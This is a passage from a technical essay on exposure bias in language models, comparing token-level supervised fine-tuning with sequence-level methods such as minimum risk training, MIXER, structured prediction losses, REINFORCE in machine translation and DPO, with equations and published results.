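A popular argument about language models resembles this one but assumes a constant error rate, so it does not involve exposure bias. With a 1% chance of error per token, 100 tokens are all correct only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that errors concentrate in a minority of key tokens and that later text often corrects earlier text. Exposure bias would make the error rate rise after a mistake, and whether it does has to be measured.

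### Measurements on older models

The best-known measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far weaker than current ones.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested a model trained on Wikipedia articles by having it continue both real text and its own output. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should be much better, increasingly so for longer prefixes. With prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, automatic quality scores differed by about 1% or less. A second test used an existing model as the true distribution of text, which allowed a new model's next-word error to be measured exactly. That error was only about 1 to 3% larger on the new model's own prefixes. Neither difference grew with prefix length. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60-token prefixes 3.61 when the prefix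 was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it.

The tests could detect damage to a prefix, since shuffling the words of a real one raised the next-word error by almost 90%. When the model wrote more text after a shuffled prefix, the effect faded, which He and colleagues called self-recovery. The worst-case bound assumes no such recovery. Still, 60 tokens is a short passage, and the prefixes came from the same kind of text as the training data.

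Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on medical text, law, computing, the Koran and film subtitles. Two annotators looked for hallucinations, which are translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found them in 1 to 2% of translations of medical text and 33 to 35% of translations from the other domains. Wang and Sennrich then continued training with minimum risk training, in which the system samples translations and learns to favour those that score well on an automatic comparison with the reference. In the unfamiliar domains, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one configuration and from 33% to 26% in another. Translation scores on medical text barely changed.

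Minimum risk training changes the prefixes and also judges whole translations, so either could explain the improvement. Wang and Sennrich also examined prefixes more directly, by giving the original system a source sentence with an unrelated translation and measuring the probability of each word. After the first few words, the system assigned the unrelated translation about the same probability as the correct one. Once a hallucination had started, the source sentence would therefore do little to correct it. This supports exposure bias as part of the cause, though most of the hallucinations remained after minimum risk training.

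In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 50-token openings from Wikipedia and let it write up to 512 tokens. They then measured how far its next-token probabilities diverged from those of an expert, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, both on real text and on text GPT-2 had written. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

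That curve has the shape the theory predicts, but the error is far below the worst case. With normal sampling, GPT-2 accumulated 39% more error than it would have without compounding, while the worst case at 512 tokens is 512 times as much error. Always choosing the most likely token raised the excess to 61%, and sampling more randomly lowered it to 25%. Training was the same each time, so much of the excess depended on how each token was chosen. Some of the measured error may also be due to GPT-2 not having been fine-tuned on the expert's text.

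Arora et al. and He et al. may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a mismatch that adds 1 or 2% to the error over 60 tokens could add considerably more over 500.

### Measurements on recent models

Researchers still measure this gap when they train small models to imitate large ones. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the measure from Arora and colleagues. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared a student model that handled both images and text, and had trained only on stored answers, with its teacher. On 1,000 answers of more than 100 tokens, the gap between the student's error on correct prefixes and its error on its own prefixes widened with length.

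The most informative recent experiment controls the number of mistakes in the prefix. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

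To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level because of the history's length. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were just as susceptible. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not count against the model.

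Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. This may be because they typically train on their own text, through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It may also be because they do more work before each answer and can recompute a step instead of continuing the pattern in the history. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't compare SFT with RLHF, because it tested finished products that developers had already trained with more than SFT.

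Length alone does not produce the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models from the same Qwen3 family keep a written counter, which stayed accurate where the running total had failed. Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding two digits, so the models presumably had fewer earlier mistakes to build on.

### When imitation is enough

If SFT trained a model perfectly, the model would write each answer as often as the demonstrators did, so its prefixes would match theirs. Exposure bias can therefore do harm only to the extent that SFT falls short of this. Two theoretical papers examine how fast that harm grows with the length of the answer.

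Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied the favourable case, in which some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert exactly. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that training with the SFT loss leaves a shortfall in reward of at most

8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length T does not appear. If an answer gets one score between 0 and 1, the guarantee is the same for 100 tokens as for 10,000, provided that the set of policies doesn't grow with length. A transformer, the usual design for language models, meets this condition more easily because it uses the same weights at every position.

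The older analysis starts from the average error per step. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one answer in ten contains a single error, or that one in a thousand is wrong at every step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the share of answers that contain any error. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both have produced the same prefix, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the prefixes come from the expert or the learner. The mismatch of prefixes therefore adds no further error to this bound.

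Human writers vary their wording, and this variation makes the guarantee improve more slowly with the number of demonstrations. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length when the whole answer gets one score. Foster and colleagues also proved that, in this favourable case, no method that consults the expert during training, DAgger included, can improve on these guarantees for every set of policies. In their experiments, imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari player did about equally well at all lengths. On a task closer to language, closing brackets in the right order, performance fell as sequences grew, which they attributed to longer sequences needing a more complex network.

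The assumption that the model can match the expert exactly is doubtful for language, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops it. The paper measures the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole answers, which is zero when the two are identical. In some problems, the best available model is at a distance of ε², but minimizing the SFT loss leads to one at a distance of order ε²T, up to a limit, where T is the answer's length in tokens. If the best possible distance is 0.001, SFT might end up at around 0.1 for 100 tokens, and more for longer answers.

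They then asked whether a different loss would help, and the result is some of the best theoretical support for the granularity hypothesis. Error can grow with T under any loss that is a sum of separate terms for each token, and under some methods that train on the learner's own prefixes. A loss based on the whole answer can avoid this growth while using only stored text, with the same prefixes as SFT. This loss takes the ratio of two models' probabilities for the complete answer and passes it through a function that stays between −1 and 1. That limit prevents one very unlikely token from dominating the total, and it means the loss no longer splits into a sum over tokens.

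This does not show that RLHF benefits in the same way. The loss requires a search over pairs of models, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical. They also give evidence that, in general, no efficient method can do much better than the token-level losses. Their proof of this limit uses models that, unlike a transformer, have separate parameters for each position, and whose best possible error is exponentially small. The learner also copies an expert, whereas RLHF maximizes a learned reward.

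### Does RLHF work by relieving exposure bias?

RLHF trains on the model's own answers, so it could teach the model to cope with its own mistakes. One argument is that much of RLHF's advantage may come from this. The evidence is a figure in the report on Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. The figure shows the scores a reward model gave to answers from successive versions. An SFT model trained on Meta's own annotations scored almost as well as the RLHF versions, and far better than a version labelled "Mix". On this argument, if RLHF adds so little to good SFT, it may be doing little more than correcting exposure bias.

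The figure does not support that conclusion. The SFT model wrote the scored answers from its own prefixes, so its scores already include any harm from exposure bias. High scores suggest that the harm was small. The argument also depends on "Mix" being the pretrained model, but the label more likely refers to SFT on a mixture of data sets. In that case, the largest improvement came from better examples, with the loss and the source of the prefixes unchanged. A small difference in reward also need not mean a small difference in preference. A one-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, but it can look minor on a chart where scores for different prompts vary by several points.

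The early summarization results limit how much exposure bias can explain. Removing it can bring a model closer to the people it imitates, but gives no reason to expect the model to surpass them. Exposure bias could account for some of the gap between the SFT model's 43% win rate against the Reddit posters and the 50% expected of a perfect imitator, but not for the RLHF model's win rate above 50%. The posters' summaries were also only 24 to 48 tokens long, a range in which He and colleagues found almost no effect. Exposure bias could matter more in InstructGPT's longer answers, but the published win rates don't show how much.

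A further objection is that a language model can't delete a token such as "1923" once it has written it, whereas a driver who drifts can steer back. On this view, u in the DAgger bound is as large as the entire loss from a wrong answer, and training on flawed prefixes doesn't help.

The objection is right about short, direct answers, but a model can also correct itself in later text. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. All of them corrected some of the errors, including models not advertised as trained to do so, but only DeepSeek's R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. On one set of mathematics problems, two ordinary models recovered about as well as QwQ, a model built for reasoning. A model can therefore learn from practice on flawed prefixes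 when its answers include written reasoning, although the ability to recover doesn't depend entirely on special training.

For a short answer about the bridge, reinforcement learning can still make the wrong year, "1923", less likely after "The bridge opened in". That prefix is correct and SFT trains on it too, so the improvement comes from penalizing a wrong answer. The penalty would help even if the model had never seen one of its own mistakes in a prefix.

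## Sequence-level training in machine translation

Machine translation researchers tried sequence-level training several years before RLHF. They trained networks on source sentences paired with human reference translations, using the same token-level loss as SFT, which the translation literature calls cross-entropy or maximum likelihood. But they judged finished translations by BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's one- to four-word phrases also occur in the reference and penalizes translations that are too short. They scored summaries with ROUGE, a similar measure of overlap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) lists both this mismatch between training loss and test score and exposure bias as reasons for using reinforcement learning.

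The main experiments used automatic scores rather than human preferences as rewards. These scores usually came from comparing the output with a reference, so the results apply to RLHF only by analogy.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from a random start. A random model chooses among some 10,000 words at every step and almost never writes a sentence that earns a useful score. Their algorithm, MIXER (mixed incremental cross-entropy reinforce), therefore changes over gradually:

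1. The model trains with the token-level loss alone until it predicts the next word reasonably well.
2. Training keeps the token-level loss on each sentence except for the last two or three words. The model writes those itself, BLEU or ROUGE scores the complete sentence, and REINFORCE uses the score to update the model on the words it wrote.
3. After a few passes through the data, REINFORCE takes over another two or three words from the end. This repeats until the model writes the whole sentence.

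The experiments tested the method on translating TED talk subtitles from German to English, writing headlines for news articles and captioning images. The table also includes data as demonstrator, a method that trains on some of the model's own words but keeps the token-level loss.

| Task and score | Token-level loss | Data as demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
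| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, data as demonstrator achieved 80% of MIXER's gain, which leaves little of the gain to attribute to whole-sentence scoring. It achieved about a quarter of MIXER's gain for captions and made the score worse for headlines. Headlines averaged about 10 words, so exposure bias may have done little harm there.

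MIXER also had the advantage of being trained on the same score used to test it. When Ranzato and colleagues trained the headline model on ROUGE and tested it on BLEU, it scored 5.80, well below the token-level model's 8.16. When they trained it on BLEU instead, it scored 9.32. Scoring whole headlines therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the training score matched the test score.

### Minimum risk training

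MIXER learns from one sampled output at a time, while *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compares many outputs for the same sentence. The method samples up to 100 candidate translations, adds the reference, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and minimizes the average loss, or risk, under those probabilities.

In the paper's example, three candidates A, B and C have scores of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83.

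Minimum risk training, applied to a model that had finished token-level training, added up to 7.2 BLEU points in Chinese-to-English translation, 1.4 in English-to-French and 1.6 in English-to-German. Shen and colleagues suspected that Chinese-to-English gained more partly because its data included four references per sentence, and partly because Chinese and English are more distantly related. Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred the minimum risk version in about 54% of cases and the token-level version in about 23%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that translation quality improved as well as BLEU scores.

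Shen and colleagues also trained the model on different scores, using the same method. Training on BLEU raised BLEU on the Chinese-to-English validation set from 30.48 to 36.71. Training on NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare phrases, raised it only to 32.32, and training on an edit-distance score lowered it to 30.14. All three runs scored whole translations, so granularity can't explain the gap of more than six BLEU points between the best and worst.

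### Sequence-level losses without reinforcement learning

Pre-neural translation systems used a family of sequence-level losses, most of which did not come from reinforcement learning. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott et al., 2017) applied these losses to a neural translation model. This is the closest the translation literature comes to a direct test of the granularity hypothesis.

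Let x be the source sentence, z the reference and C a set of candidate translations by the model. The cost of a candidate y is one minus its BLEU score against z, and y* is the candidate with the lowest cost. The token likelihood loss is the SFT loss on the reference:

L = −Σ_t log π(z_t | x, z_<t)

The other losses use p(y), the model's probability for a whole candidate, adjusted for length by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. Sequence likelihood raises the share of the best candidate among all the candidates:

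L = −log [p(y*) / Σ_{y in C} p(y)]

Expected risk is the average cost, as in minimum risk training:

L = Σ_{y in C} cost(y) p(y) / Σ_{y in C} p(y)

The max-margin loss compares y* with ŷ, the candidate that the model currently scores highest:

L = max[0, cost(ŷ) − cost(y*) − s(y*) + s(ŷ)]

where s is the model's average raw score per token, before conversion into probabilities. Two variants complete the set. Multi-margin applies the same comparison to every candidate, and softmax-margin adds each candidate's cost to its score inside the sum in sequence likelihood, so that bad candidates count for more.

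The three candidates in the illustration by Shen and colleagues show how these losses differ. Their costs are 0 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, and the expected risk, which is the average cost, is 0.5 at the initial probabilities. The expected risk changes with a candidate's log-probability at a rate equal to the candidate's share of the probability times the difference between its cost and the average. This rate is −0.1 for A, +0.1 for B and 0 for C. Training therefore raises A, lowers B and leaves C alone, because C's cost equals the average. The average cost serves as the baseline does in REINFORCE.

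The sequence-likelihood loss changes at rates of −0.8, +0.5 and +0.3 with respect to the scores of A, B and C, so training lowers the scores of both B and C. It would lower C's score even if C were almost as good as A. The max-margin loss does not depend on C. It falls to zero once A's score exceeds B's by at least 0.7, the difference in their costs, and training then stops changing the two scores. In practice, Edunov and colleagues rescaled this margin.

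Candidates were generated from the model by sampling or beam search. Sampling draws complete translations at random according to the model's probabilities. Beam search builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search gave better results for every number of candidates tried, and most experiments used 16. Unlike Shen and colleagues, Edunov and colleagues left the reference out of the set because including it could destabilize training. With the reference included, the model could lower the loss by giving almost everything a low probability, as long as the reference kept a slightly higher one.

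The main experiment used about 160,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, again from German to English. Each sequence-level run started from a model trained at the token level and combined the sequence-level loss with some token-level loss. The results are averages over five runs.

| Loss | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 31.78 |
| Token likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | 32.55 |
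| Multi-margin | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | 32.71 |
| Expected risk | 32.84 |

All the sequence-level losses beat both token-level losses and scored within 0.3 points of one another. The improvement is modest but real, since the standard deviations were 0.1 or less. Label smoothing, a small change to the token-level loss that discourages the model from assigning too much probability to any one word, raised the score by 0.45 points, and expected risk added another 0.61.

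The gains were larger for weaker models. Training with expected risk added 2.75 BLEU points to an older kind of network that started at 23.93. On an English-to-French task with 35.5 million sentence pairs, it added 0.37 to one strong model and 0.20 to a stronger one. Extra token-level training on the portion of the data closest to the test data added 0.24 to the stronger model, slightly more than expected risk on the full data.

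### Mixed losses and fresh candidates

Edunov and colleagues got better results from combining token-level loss with expected risk, a sequence-level loss, than from expected risk alone, which suggests that token-level loss is not simply an inferior objective. In runs with five candidates per sentence, the smoothed token-level model scored 32.21. Continuing training with expected risk alone raised the score to 32.45, while a mixture that gave the token-level loss a weight of 0.3 reached 32.85. Choosing between the two losses at random for each sentence gave 32.61. The token-level loss may have kept the model close to fluent human text, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, while expected risk adjusted the model's choices.

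Generating new candidates throughout training gave the 32.85. Generating them once, before sequence-level training began, gave 32.44, which kept only about a third of the gain over the token-level model. The loss, the score and the original source of the candidates were the same in both cases, so the other two thirds came from keeping the candidates up to date. Edunov and colleagues explain that the model may learn to rank a stored set correctly after a single update, and the set then doesn't include the mistakes the model makes next. Training on stored candidates was 26 times as fast, however. The same trade-off arises between online and offline training on preferences.

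### What the translation results can support

The results of Edunov and colleagues fit the prediction that judging whole answers without reinforcement learning should recover most of RLHF's advantage. Expected risk is closely related to REINFORCE, although it averages over several candidates, and the beam search candidates are not random samples from the policy. The margin losses and sequence likelihood are further from reinforcement learning, yet they achieved between half and four fifths of expected risk's gain over the smoothed token-level loss. Edunov and colleagues did not run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the same model. They listed a published score of 28.53 for actor-critic, one such algorithm, but it came from a different and weaker system. The experiment therefore shows that sequence-level losses can help without reinforcement learning, but not what reinforcement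 learning would have added.

It doesn't isolate granularity either, because the training text changed along with the loss. The token-level model trained on human references, while the sequence-level models also trained on their own candidates, including bad ones. The sequence likelihood loss, for example, has two parts. The first, −log p(y*), is the SFT loss on the model's best candidate, averaged over tokens, which amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning. The second, log Σ p(y), lowers the probability of all the candidates, so that on balance only the best one becomes more likely. A run with the first part alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from better text and how much from negative examples, but the paper does not include one.

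The evaluation metric is also a confound. The sequence-level losses used BLEU directly, which was also the test metric, while the token-level loss did not. In the paper's headline-generation experiment, training on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, raised ROUGE-1 from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, from 18.10 to 17.61. If the headlines had improved overall, both scores should have risen.

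Human ratings suggest that some of these score gains reflect little improvement in translation quality. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that a reinforcement learning stage improved BLEU but "barely improves the human impression of the translation quality". The comparison covered only 500 sentences, and the BLEU gain was just 0.81 after combining several models, so raters could have missed a small real improvement. Human ratings can also improve while BLEU falls. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes training on BLEURT, a metric that resembles a reward model because it learns from human ratings. For Japanese to English, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75 while BLEURT rose. Yet human judges found that BLEURT training produced translations that left out less of the meaning, though they were no more fluent.

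### Does the reward matter at all?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic doubt about whether the reward causes the improvement. They applied REINFORCE with a reward based on BLEU to a German-to-English system, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

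A constant reward contains no information about quality, and the updates it produces average to zero, but individual updates are not zero. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9. With a reward of 1, REINFORCE raises the word's logit by 0.1 when it samples the word and lowers it by 0.9 when it samples another. These changes cancel on average, but nine draws out of ten make the likely word more likely. Translation training draws only a few samples per context, so Choshen and colleagues expected probability to concentrate on words that were already likely, which they called the peakiness effect. In their run with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Earlier work on text generation had found that sharpening a model's probabilities can improve its output without any new information.

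A simulation suggested that REINFORCE also learns too slowly to do much else. Choshen and colleagues took next-word probabilities from a real system with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. They gave a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for the rest. After 100,000 updates, the target had become the most likely token only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million updates. In the real system, when the correct word did not rank first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

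They also proved that minimum risk training, in the form that rescales probabilities within the sample, does not maximize the expected reward. Their counterexample has one adjustable number. The expected reward is highest when that number is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. The error is small in this case, with an expected reward of 0.560 instead of 0.5625, but the method has no general guarantee.

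If peakiness explained the gains in translation, judging whole sentences would have contributed nothing to them. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the model had little to learn in the earlier experiment because the reward came from data it had already trained on. They ran two versions of the experiment with TED talks, one with a model that had already trained on the same talks and one with a model that had trained on a different collection and had to adapt. During reinforcement learning, the model received a BLEU score for each of its translations but never saw the references.

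| Training | BLEU, same data | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward minus average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on references | – | 29.38 |

On the same data, all the gains were small, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer failed to reproduce the gain from a constant reward. In the new domain, the BLEU reward produced a large gain and the constant reward none. The constant reward sharpened the model's probabilities there at least as much as the BLEU reward did, so peakiness alone did not improve the translations. These results are convincing evidence that the reward can matter, but peakiness may still explain the small improvement Choshen and colleagues saw on their own system, a larger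 one trained on different data.

The peakiness argument is also a weaker objection to Edunov and colleagues' results. If every candidate had the same cost, the expected risk would be constant, because the candidates' shares of probability add up to one, and training would not change the model. Choshen and colleagues saw only a small peakiness effect when they simulated minimum risk training.

Two comparisons in the new-domain column bear directly on granularity. In the first, subtracting the average reward added almost two points to REINFORCE's score, though both versions rewarded whole translations. The average serves as a baseline, which matters when there is only one sample per sentence. Choshen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that subtracting a constant from the reward prevented learning, and took this as a sign that the reward was not responsible for the gains. In the second comparison,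 supervised fine-tuning beat every sequence-level method by at least 2.3 points, so a token-level loss on good examples was no handicap here. Kiegeland and Kreutzer did not intend supervised fine-tuning as a fair competitor, and it had more information, since a reference gives the right words and a BLEU score gives only a number.

Whether reference translations make good training examples depends on the model. *TAT-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on automatic translation scores beat SFT on the same training data. It attributes this to noisy references, some of which were no better than what the model could already write. In that situation, a reward can favour the model's better translations, while SFT teaches it to copy worse ones. The six-year-old system tested by Choshen and colleagues and the small systems tested by Kiegeland and Kreutzer had more to gain from human references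 than a modern language model does.

### Minimum risk training in 2026

*COMO* (Lyu and Ke, 2026) applies minimum risk training to a model that reads diagrams of molecules. The model takes an image from a patent or a chemistry paper and writes the molecule as a line of text in a standard notation. One wrong character can turn a correct molecule into an impossible one, so a small token-level error may ruin the whole answer.

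Training uses only token-level loss for the first five passes through the data, then alternates between that loss and minimum risk steps. The model samples 32 answers for each image. An answer receives up to 0.1 for describing a chemically valid molecule, 0.5 for similarity to the correct one and 0.4 for an exact match. This reward is closer to automatic checking than to human preference.

Compared with token-level training on the original data, the best-performing version raised exact-match accuracy on three benchmarks containing images from real documents: from 71.0% to 89.1% on JPO, from 75.8% to 88.2% on ACS and from 66.6% to 77.2% on WildMol-10K. On the other seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.0 points. As in the experiments by Edunov and colleagues, keeping the token-level loss throughout worked better than finishing with minimum risk training alone, which reached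 79.8% on ACS.

The minimum risk steps used about 83,000 additional images of real diagrams. To check whether the extra data explained the gain, Lyu and Ke added the same molecules to token-level training, and accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by less than two points or not at all. They concluded that the gain came from minimum risk training. However, their token-level loss requires labels for the position of every atom, which the real images lack, so the control used clean pictures redrawn by software, and only the minimum risk model was trained on the real images. The benchmarks with the largest gains also consist of real images, so training on them could account for part of the improvement. Lyu and Ke trained each version only once, but gains of 10 to 18 points are probably too large to be chance.

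## DPO: a sequence-level loss without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons between whole answers, without PPO or sampling during training. It is therefore a natural test of the prediction that judging whole answers without reinforcement learning recovers most of RLHF's advantage over SFT. In the original experiments on summaries and dialogue, people made the comparisons. Most later experiments used another model's ratings or assumed that the stronger model's answer was better.

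### From the reward objective to the loss

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) sums the numerator over all possible answers so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_opt. Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. The toy model earns a reward of 1 for AB or BA and succeeds 38% of the time. The optimal policy succeeds 62% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

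Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, so Rafailov and colleagues solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A reward model predicts that people will prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the unknown term β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π_opt with the policy in training gives the DPO loss on one pair:

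L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Each term with β is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The difference between the two terms is the margin. The function σ converts the margin into a predicted chance that a person prefers y_w, and the negative logarithm penalizes a low prediction. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The smaller β is, the more the policy has to change to reach a given margin.

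DPO's loss is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the language model's own probabilities in place of a score. If people's choices follow the assumed rule and the data contain enough varied pairs, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. With limited data, they can produce different models.

### What one pair does to the model

A training step moves the model in the direction

−∇L = ω [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

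where ω is β times σ(−margin). Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, ω multiplies every token. Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, write the gradient out in this form, with a weight of +ω on each token of the preferred answer and −ω on each token of the rejected one.

Suppose the toy model trains on the pair AB over BB. With β = 0.1, ω starts at 0.05. Raising the probability of AB pushes the logit of A as the first token up by 0.4ω, and lowering the probability of BB pushes it up by another 0.6ω. Training on this pair therefore makes the model more likely to start with A, even though answers that start with B succeed more often. This happens because the loss credits every token in AB, including the first, which made success less likely.

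Other pairs correct this. The table shows the pushes, before multiplication by ω, for every pair of a right and a wrong answer.

| Preferred over rejected | Product of their probabilities | Logit of A as first token | Logit of B after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB over AA | 0.0756 | 0 | +1.0 |
| AB over BB | 0.0360 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| BA over AA | 0.0840 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| BA over BB | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 |
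| Weighted sum | | −0.048 | +0.126 |

The sums are the same as the policy gradient calculated earlier. DPO's first step therefore points, on average, in the same direction as a REINFORCE step if the model has just written the pairs. After that the methods diverge, because DPO keeps using the same answers while the model changes.

The row for AB over AA also shows how a comparison of whole answers can act on a single token. Both answers start with A, so the pushes on the first token cancel. Similarly, if a person prefers "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1923", the pushes on the shared words cancel and nearly all of the update applies to the year.

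The weight ω shrinks as the margin grows, so the updates eventually stop. Rafailov and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On summaries, it produced meaningless text, including long strings of the word "when". Both methods compare the same whole answers, so granularity can't explain why only DPO works.

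### Token values hidden in the loss

Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn gave DPO a token-level reading in "From r to Q*" (2024). They treated each token as an action and considered the value V of a partial answer, the best KL-penalized score that the model can expect from that point on. For the optimal policy,

β log [π_opt(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)] = V(after y_t) − V(before y_t)

with the final reward taking the place of V after the last token. When these differences are added up over an answer, all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the answer's reward minus the value of the prompt, which is β log Z(x) and cancels between the two answers in a pair. The loss on whole answers is therefore also a loss on token values.

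With β = 1, the toy model's value is 0.50 at the start, 0.42 after A and 0.62 after B. A fully trained DPO policy would give A a log-ratio of −0.09 as the first token and B a log-ratio of +0.12. These nearly match the token scores of −0.08 and +0.12 found earlier from the chances of success, even though no one labeled individual tokens.

"Sequence-level" therefore accurately describes the comparisons DPO learns from, but the trained policy can still score each token separately. It is guaranteed to do so only at the optimum and with enough varied pairs. If the only pair were AB preferred over BB, the model could lower the loss by changing the probabilities at just the first token, just the second, or both.

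### DPO against SFT on the same preferred answers

DPO trains on better answers than the original SFT stage did, so the fairest simple comparison is SFT on the preferred answer from each pair, which Rafailov and colleagues called Preferred-FT. On the Reddit summaries, with human preferences, Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on the SFT model it started from. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, and the SFT model's to PPO's 43% of the time. DPO recovered all of PPO's advantage here, as the hypothesis predicts, though the PPO runs may have been weak. In the dialogue experiment, a publicly available PPO model did no better than the base model.

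Preferred-FT could teach the model little because the summaries in each pair came from a similar model. Perfectly imitating the preferred summaries would only make it write like the better of two of its usual attempts.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching et al., 2023) ran a similar test with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraFeedback, a set of prompts that each have four answers rated by GPT-4. After a first round of SFT, the model was trained further with either SFT on the top-rated answers or DPO, which compared the top-rated answer with one of the other three. DPO improved the model's chat scores, while more SFT lowered them. However, the standard SFT settings had a peak learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, so larger training steps may have caused some of the drop. DPO also needed the first round of SFT. Without it, the model scored only 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test,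 and had trouble with the format of a conversation.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed all answers from UltraFeedback that came from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. The preferred answers were better than the rejected ones but came from models weaker than the two being trained. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite case in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT alone and used the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest out of five.

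| Experiment | Before | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues, MT-Bench | 6.64 | 6.19 | 7.00 |
| Tunstall and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 85.7 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Geng and colleagues, Llama 3B, average of 8 tests | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
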